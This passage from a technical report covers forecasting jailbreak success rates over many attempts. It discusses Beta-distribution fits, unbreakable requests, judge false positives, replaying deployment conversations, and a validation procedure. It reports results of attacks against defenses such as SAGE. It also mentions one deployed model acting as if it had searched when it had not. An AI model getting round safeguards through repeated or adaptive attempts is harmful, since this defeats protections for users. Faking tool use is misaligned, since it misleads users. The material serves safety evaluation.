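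Ordinary changes of wording shifted θ by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The 19% and 28% figures are the highest of 25 estimates, and picking the highest favors overestimates, but chance can't plausibly explain a 200,000-fold difference. More attempts with the original wording won't reveal the risk from rewording.

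To predict the risk of unseen rewordings, the researchers did not fit a line. Let F(τ) be the share of test requests with a θ of at most τ. If deployment requests are independent draws from the same source, the chance that at least one of D exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^D

Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the rewordings and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. They report reliable predictions at different thresholds but give no average error.

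This test was easier than forecasting a real deployment. Each request had 25 rewordings, which were split at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the deployment set (own calculation). The experiment therefore tested new wordings of familiar requests, not new topics. The deployment set was also only about 2.3 times as large as the test set.

The formula also can't predict a request riskier than the riskiest one in the test. If τ is the highest θ in the test, F(τ) is 1, so the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero for any D. Under a 30/70 split, the riskiest request overall has a 70% chance of landing in the deployment set, where it would exceed every test request (own arithmetic). A straight line fitted to the highest scores can be extended to forecast scores beyond those in the test set, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of θ could improve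 such forecasts.

### Kinds of request that the test set lacks

For each question, the 2025 experiments used prompts that a single model generated from a single instruction. Real traffic is more mixed, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that the straight-line forecast did worse on it. They used prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and defined θ as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was lower than the true worst case for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

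Their analysis divides the forecast error into three parts:

- **Noise in the highest scores.** The usual estimates of rarity make the fitted line too steep on average, which pushes forecasts up. This may be why the 2025 forecasts were more often too high than too low.
- **Curvature.** If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low. If they level off, it is too high.
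- **Missing kinds of request.** A risky kind can be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the other requests, and the forecast can be far too low.

The last problem can arise even when the test set is a random sample of the traffic, and fitting a better curve can't solve it if the common requests carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 in a small model. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of actual risk, so a developer would need separate measurements to check the result.

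### Traffic that is mostly harmless

Most users of a deployed model don't ask for anything harmful. Feng and colleagues extended SABER to this case by assuming that each incoming prompt is harmful with probability h and that the judge never flags the answer to a harmless prompt. N is now the total number of prompts, and θ again follows a Beta distribution across harmful prompts.

If each harmful prompt concerns a new, randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average θ, α/(α + β). The formula printed in the paper leaves out h and so treats all traffic as harmful. With h restored, the chance is (own correction)

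1 − (1 − h × α/(α + β))^N

If all the harmful prompts instead target one request, the chance is

1 − ₂F₁(−N, α; α + β; h)

where ₂F₁ is the hypergeometric function, which standard mathematical software can compute. For large N, it simplifies to

1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × (N × h)^(−α)

This is SABER's usual power law with N × h, the expected number of harmful prompts, in place of N.

In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, if one in 1,000 prompts is harmful, 10,000 prompts will include about ten harmful ones. The chance that at least one succeeds is 60% if they concern different requests and 40% if they all concern the same request (own arithmetic). Ten different requests will probably include an easy one, whereas a single request may be hard to break however often the attacker tries. The uncorrected formula gives almost 100%.

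The assumption of a perfect judge matters more here than on a benchmark. In a million prompts with the same mix, 1,000 different harmful requests would produce about 91 real failures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would add about 100 false alarms, which is more than the real failures (own arithmetic).

### Replaying past conversations

A developer can test a new model on traffic from an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take anonymized ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automatic grader then counts failures in 20 categories, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the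 GPT-5 series.

Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, compared with a predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live product. The changing mix of conversations mattered less, and with a perfect replay the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

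Assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one worked surprisingly well. Replaying conversations gave better forecasts in only 11 of the 20 categories. Failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replaying gave better forecasts in eight of those, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor.

Outside evaluators cannot access these logs, but they can replay public conversations. With 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

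Replaying conversations counts failures directly, so it cannot measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. For example, Williams and colleagues note that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. If one million conversations produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is three per million, or up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations (own arithmetic). Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the inputs.

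*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such small probabilities with as few as 200 calls to the model and no access to its internals. The method moves step by step towards prompts that cause worse behavior and tracks how rare each step is. However, it generates its prompts from random numbers and has so far been used to measure only excessively long and repetitive answers. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but not to estimate how often real users will see a failure.

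## Checking whether a cheap prediction can be trusted

The confidence interval around a forecast assumes that the statistical model behind it is right. That assumption may be wrong if some requests never get a harmful response however often they are tried, if attempts depend on one another, if the judge makes mistakes, or if the system changes after the test. Evaluators can find many of these problems in data they already have.

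### Requests that never break

Under a plain Beta distribution, every request has some chance of breaking, so the predicted ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. In practice, θ may be exactly zero for some requests, for example because a filter blocks the same prompt every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of SABER for this case. If a share π of the requests is unbreakable and the rest follow a Beta distribution, then

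ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β))

and the curve levels off at 1 − π.

With 100 attempts per request, an evaluator often can't tell whether π, the share of unbreakable requests, is zero. The table compares the Beta(0.4, 4) example with an invented benchmark in which 10% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow Beta(0.55, 4.9). Both have 159 requests, and the counts are my own calculations, averaged over many samples.

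| | Beta(0.4, 4), π = 0 | Beta(0.55, 4.9), π = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with no success in 100 attempts | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Exactly one success | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Two to five successes | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Six or more successes | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| ASR@100 | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| ASR@1,000 | 89.4% | 85.3% |
| ASR@10,000 | 95.8% | 88.7% |
| ASR@N for unlimited N | 100% | 90% |

The counts differ by at most 3.5 requests, but each count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four to six. Even a test designed specifically to tell these two curves apart, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the unbreakable requests in only about three out of ten samples (own arithmetic).

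For a robust model, the two forecasts can differ by a factor of two. In the earlier example with α = 0.02 and β = 4, about ten of 159 requests break within 100 attempts, and ASR@10,000 is 14.7%. If instead 93% of requests were unbreakable and the rest followed Beta(1.5, 19.6), about ten would still break within 100 attempts, but ASR@10,000 would be 7.0%. The two cases would also differ in the number of requests with exactly one success, about three in the first and one in the second (own arithmetic), but that is weak evidence for choosing between the forecasts.

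The sign to look for is therefore a shortage of requests with only one or two successes, compared with what the plain fit predicts. To check it formally, the evaluator fits the counts again with π as a third parameter. The likelihood of a request with no successes becomes

π + (1 − π) × B(α, n + β)/B(α, β)

and the likelihood of every other request is the usual beta-binomial one multiplied by 1 − π. Adding π should raise the total log-likelihood by more than about 1.35 before the evaluator treats it as significant at the 5% level (own derivation from the standard test for a parameter at the edge of its range). A smaller gain doesn't show that π is zero. In the table's example, the expected gain is below that threshold even though 10% of the requests are unbreakable.

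A request that is unbreakable for one attack may also be breakable for another. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, each of 100 requests had one fixed prompt, which a classifier screened 100 times. The classifier blocked every attempt on 86 requests, none on ten and some on four. When a different attack varied its text at random, at least one prompt got past the classifier on 53 requests, although only 16 of those led to a harmful answer. An evaluator should therefore report π together with the attack and the safeguards, because it is not a property of the model alone.

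More attempts can't prove that θ is zero either, since 10,000 failures in a row are consistent with a θ of up to 0.03% (own arithmetic). But the evaluator only needs to know whether a request breaks within N attempts, and a direct test can show that.

### A distribution with the wrong shape

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that n attempts can't resolve success probabilities between 0 and 1/n, which determine ASR@N when N is large. Fitting a Beta distribution means assuming how probabilities are distributed in that range. If the assumption is wrong, a larger sample may not help. Kazdan and colleagues proved that, as the number of attempts on a fixed set of requests grows, their forecast converges to the one from the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may not equal the true success rate. With that much data, an evaluator could count how many requests succeed within N attempts.

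Kazdan and colleagues also describe how a small sample can lead to the wrong exponent. Suppose the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly:

0.95 × N^(−0.5) + 0.05 × N^(−0.05)

Between 10 and 100 attempts, the first term dominates and the share of requests still unbroken falls from 34.5% to 13.5%. Extending that trend gives 2.1% at 10,000 attempts. The true share is 4.1%, about twice as high, because by then about three quarters of the remaining requests belong to the slow term (own arithmetic). A slow term makes the fitted exponent α fall as the sample grows, so evaluators should fit α at 10, 30 and 100 attempts per request and compare the results.

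The forecast overstates the risk in this example and in the one with unbreakable requests, but in SABER's main experiment the forecasts more often understated it. A safety margin in one direction therefore doesn't protect against a wrong distribution.

A mismatch may already be visible at the number of attempts the evaluator has made. Zhang and colleagues applied a Beta model with an unbreakable share to their results for the SAGE defense:

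| Target model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

All three forecasts for 1,000 attempts are below what the researchers had already measured at 100, which is impossible because ASR@N can't fall as N grows. They drew no conclusions from the forecasts. They attribute the failure to using a single Beta distribution, which could not represent the two peaks in the data, one for requests that break on nearly every attempt and one for requests that rarely break.

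I doubt two peaks are the whole explanation. On Gemma, the sample had only 22 successes across 15 requests, so no request could have succeeded more than eight times in 100 attempts. On Llama, I calculate from the published totals that at most three requests could have succeeded nearly every time.

The fitting method is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues matched the mean and spread of the counts instead of maximizing the likelihood. A maximum-likelihood fit with π above zero reproduces the measured ASR@n exactly (own derivation), so it could not have missed by 12 points on Llama. Their result is still a useful warning, but it doesn't directly test SABER, which uses maximum likelihood.

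Because of the same property, agreement between the predicted and measured ASR@n is only weak evidence for a fit with π. It is no evidence for SABER's anchored estimator, which starts from the measured ASR@n. Even if evaluators report the anchored forecast, they should also calculate ASR@n from the plain fit's α and β, because a large gap between the calculated and measured values is a warning.

A fuller check compares the whole set of observed success counts with simulated ones. The evaluator draws 159 values of θ from the fitted distribution, simulates 100 attempts for each, and repeats this a few thousand times. With Beta(0.4, 4), an average of about three requests per simulation would have more than 50 successes (own arithmetic). If the real sample had 20 such requests, the true distribution would probably have a second peak that the fitted one lacks.

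Feng and colleagues ran this kind of check on their 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. SABER's average error was 2.9 points in the three combinations that failed the check and 1.2 points in the nine that passed (own arithmetic). The check therefore seems to give some warning of larger errors, although three failures are too few to say how much. Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to too many requests on which the attack almost never or almost always succeeds.

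If the check fails, the evaluator can fit a separate distribution to each kind of request, or use a mixture of Beta distributions as Tironi and colleagues did. Both options add parameters, and 159 requests are enough to estimate only a few, so a direct test is usually better on a small benchmark.

### Attempts that are not independent

Repeated identical responses make 100 attempts look like more evidence than they are. If each request has only ten distinct attempts, each stored ten times, a request with θ = 0.02 has an 82% chance of showing no successes, compared with 13% for 100 independent attempts. In the extreme case, all 100 attempts on a request are copies of one response, so every request has either 0 or 100 successes. A beta-binomial fit to these counts gives a flat curve. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the fit would predict an ASR@1,000 of about 9% instead of 89% (own arithmetic).

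The share of distinct responses, described earlier, reveals this fault. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 stored experiments and found the fault in every experiment where the attack produced a single fixed prompt, including in three earlier rounds of tests. A low share can also have harmless causes, so evaluators should count distinct prompts as well as distinct responses, and check the temperature and random seed before discarding any data.

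Attempts can also depend on when they took place, for instance if the provider changes something during the test. To check this, split each request's n attempts into an earlier and a later half. If a request has k successes in total and their order is random, the number in the first half has variance

k(n − k)/(4(n − 1))

around k/2 (own derivation). Add up the squared differences from k/2 over all requests and divide by the sum of these variances. The result should be close to 1. A much larger value means that θ changed during the test, and the evaluator should rerun the attempts in random order.

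A more serious problem is that a forecast based on independent attempts may be far too low for attackers who learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier results. Even without such learning, 100 attempts per request broke 12 of 100 requests against the defense mentioned earlier, which stopped 99.8% of single attempts.

Suppose an attacker's chance of success per attempt, θ, starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% of its current value after every failure. The attacker then has a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 9.5% if θ stays constant. Within ten attempts, the chances are 1.3% and 1.0%, so a short test would show almost no difference (own arithmetic).

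A longer test can reveal that an attack is learning from earlier attempts. At each attempt number, the evaluator calculates the share of still unbroken requests that break. If attempts are independent and each request's θ is constant, this share can only fall or stay the same, because the easier requests break first. If it clearly rises, the attack is improving and the formulas don't apply.

The evaluator can sometimes restore independence by counting each complete run of an attack as one attempt. This works if, for example, an adaptive attack uses up to 20 prompts and then starts again with no memory of earlier runs. θ is then the chance that a whole run succeeds, and N is the number of runs. If the attacker carries lessons from one run or request to the next, the attempts are not independent, and only a test of the full attack at the full budget gives a reliable figure.

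### Judge errors at scale

As mentioned earlier, a judge's false alarms add up over many attempts. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it marks 63% of perfectly safe requests as broken after 1,000 attempts. If the false-positive rate is f and the judge catches every harmful answer, the share of requests that appear unbroken is the true share multiplied by

(1 − f)^N

With f = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this factor is 0.37. The apparent ASR@1,000 rises from 89.4% to 96.1% for the vulnerable example and from 10.7% to 67.2% for the robust one (own arithmetic).

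Harmful answers that the judge misses matter much less, provided it misses them at random. If it catches a share s of harmful answers, each θ becomes s × θ, which has roughly the same effect as reducing N to s × N. Missing half of all harmful answers would lower the two rates only to 86.0% and 9.5% (own arithmetic). But if the judge always misses one kind of harm, requests for that kind of harm will appear never to succeed, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

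The judge's false positives also distort small samples. In the robust example, about ten requests break within 100 attempts. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 14 false breaks (own arithmetic), so the fit would reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior.

### What is known about judge accuracy

Few of the measurements behind these methods come with an estimate of the judge's accuracy at the precision required. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with one researcher's labels for 100 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68. This corresponds to agreement on roughly 85 of the 100 answers (own arithmetic, assuming that the judge and the researcher flagged similar shares).

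The judge's error rate on ordinary answers could differ from 15%, because the researchers deliberately included 30 answers on which other judges disagreed, and about 60% of the answers were harmful, whereas most answers in a test of a robust model are refusals. None of the answers came from the repeated attempts or the four models in the study. A hundred labels are also far too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the evaluator would need about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms (own arithmetic).

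Two other results from the study suggest that the judge rarely flags plain refusals. With SAGE in place, random text variation produced no flagged answers in 10,000 attempts each on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. If the false-positive rate was the same for both models, it was at most 0.015%. Even at that rate, the judge could wrongly mark 14% of safe requests as broken at N = 1,000 (own arithmetic). Long or evasive answers are probably harder to judge than refusals.

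Zhang and colleagues also ran a second judge, a classifier called WildGuard, on the same 310,000 responses, and it agreed with GPT-5-mini on 87.6% of them. In the test where they disagreed most, 41 of 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts according to GPT-5-mini, and 99 did according to WildGuard. The defense in that test rewords the request, and WildGuard often flagged answers that repeated the harmful intent but gave no help. A classifier that looks for harmful content is therefore a poor substitute for a judge that checks whether the model completed the task.

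Changing the judge can also change the predicted growth in risk. Feng and colleagues estimated α for random text variation against Llama-3.1-8B at 0.81 with HarmBench's classifier as the judge and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. With ten times as many attempts, 15% of the previously unbroken requests would remain unbroken under HarmBench's classifier and 29% under GPT-4.1-mini (own arithmetic).

An evaluator also cannot correct for false positives afterwards without knowing their rate, f, very precisely. In the robust example, f is 0.1%, and dividing the apparent unbroken share by (1 − f)^N recovers the true rate of 10.7%. An evaluator who believes f is 0.08% would get a corrected rate of 27%, and one who believes it is 0.12% would get a rate below zero (own arithmetic).

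Evaluators can catch false alarms by checking the answers that the judge flagged. False alarms tend to be scattered, so evaluators should start with requests that have only one or two successes and read those answers or give them to a second judge. In the robust example, this means reading at most a few dozen answers. In a direct test with early stopping, the reviewer should check each success before the software drops the request.

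Evaluators also need to check for failed calls to the judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that their evaluation software scores failed calls as safe, so an outage makes a model look robust. They accepted a set of results only if the run had finished normally and contained all 10,000 verdicts in readable form.

### Changes after the fit

Feng and colleagues stress that α and β apply to a particular combination of request set, attack, target and judge. On GPT-4.1-mini, using HarmBench's classifier, they estimated an α of 0.16 for ADV-LLM, 0.37 for random text variation and 0.99 for Jailbreak-R1. Making ten times as many attempts would leave 69%, 43% and 10% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken, respectively (own arithmetic). A forecast for one attack is therefore of little use for predicting the results of another.

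New requests or new wording also require fresh data, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change θ by several orders of magnitude. If only the mix of topics changes, the evaluator can forecast each topic separately and reweight the results, provided each topic has enough requests.

Changing the model's settings can matter as much as changing its version. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 0, one attack's successes fell from 96 to 83 of 100 requests without a defense, and from 59 to 16 with SAGE. They explain that SAGE makes the model decide whether to refuse in the same response as its answer, so each attempt at temperature 1 gives the attacker a new decision as well as a new answer.

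New safeguards don't reduce single-attempt and many-attempt success rates by the same factor. SemanticSmooth, a defense that rewords a request several times and takes a vote on the answers, cut the single-attempt success rate of random text variation on Llama-3.1-8B from 11.3% to 3.7%. An evaluator who reduced the old success rate over 100 attempts (ASR@100) of 89% by the same factor would have predicted 29%, but the measured rate was 67%.

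A change meant to improve a safeguard can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues expected SAGE to work better if the model had to state an explicit verdict after its safety analysis. On Qwen2.5-7B, the change raised the number of broken requests from 22 to 86 out of 100. Even a small edit to a system prompt is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

Some results carry over from one model to another, such as those of a filter that checks only the prompt, because it blocks the same prompts whichever model it protects. In one test of such a filter, random text variation got past it on 93 of 100 requests for all three target models. The attack then succeeded on 84% of those requests on Llama, 68% on Qwen and 37% on Gemma. After a model update, the evaluator can keep the filter's results and retest only the prompts that got through.

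An evaluator can check whether an old forecast still holds by making ten new attempts on each request and comparing ASR@10 with the original data. This takes 1,590 attempts for 159 requests. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, chance could explain a difference of up to about 5.5 points (own arithmetic). A larger difference means the forecast is out of date, but a smaller one is only weak evidence that it still holds, because ten attempts reveal little about the hardest requests.

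### A validation procedure

The following procedure assumes a forecast of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts on each of 159 requests:

1. **Clean the data.** Count distinct prompts and responses, compare the earlier and later attempts, confirm that every response has a verdict, and review the successes on requests with only one or two.
2. **Predict what is already known.** Draw ten of the 100 attempts on each request at random, fit the Beta distribution to them and predict ASR@100. Repeat this with many random draws and compare the average with the measured value.
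3. **Fit the full data with and without π.** Record both forecasts for N = 1,000, even if the likelihoods are nearly equal.
4. **Test a random subset at full N.** Continue a random selection of the unbroken requests to 1,000 attempts, as in the combined design described earlier.
5. **Report the range.** Give both forecasts, the direct estimate with its interval, and the attack, judge, model version, settings and safeguards to which they apply.

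Step 2 is a form of backtesting, which Schaeffer and colleagues used on synthetic data to compare ways of estimating the power-law exponent. Evaluators should use the exact Beta formula because the power-law shortcut is inaccurate at n = 10. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the anchored version would predict 76.4% instead of the true 73.6%. A single draw of ten attempts per request could also miss by about nine points by chance alone (own arithmetic), so the step needs many draws.

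A large error in step 2 is a good reason to reject the forecast, but a forecast with a small error can still be wrong. For example, the two benchmarks in the first table have almost the same ASR@10 and ASR@100 and differ only at larger N. Step 4 is therefore essential, and the evaluator should run it at the N that the report will quote. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000 even with their large store of attempts, so published tests offer little support for forecasts far beyond that scale.

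For example (own arithmetic with invented data), 117 of the 159 requests, or 73.6%, might have broken after 100 attempts. The fit without π forecasts an ASR@1,000 of 89.4%, and the fit with π forecasts 85.3%. The evaluator continues 20 of the 42 unbroken requests, and nine of them break. The direct estimate is therefore 85.5%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 92% for the listed requests.

The direct estimate is closer to the forecast with π, but the interval includes both, so 20 requests are too few to choose between them. The report should give 80% to 92% as the range and 85% as the best estimate. For harmful requests in general, the range would be wider, and the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole requests, without also resampling the attempts within each one. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a test with 100 requests and 100 attempts on each, intervals from resampling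 both requests and attempts contained the true ASR@100 in only 4% of cases.

If the decision about the model would be the same at 80% and at 92%, the evaluator can stop. Otherwise, they can keep testing the other 22 unbroken requests, up to 1,000 attempts each. This takes at most 19,800 further attempts and replaces the forecast with a direct measurement.
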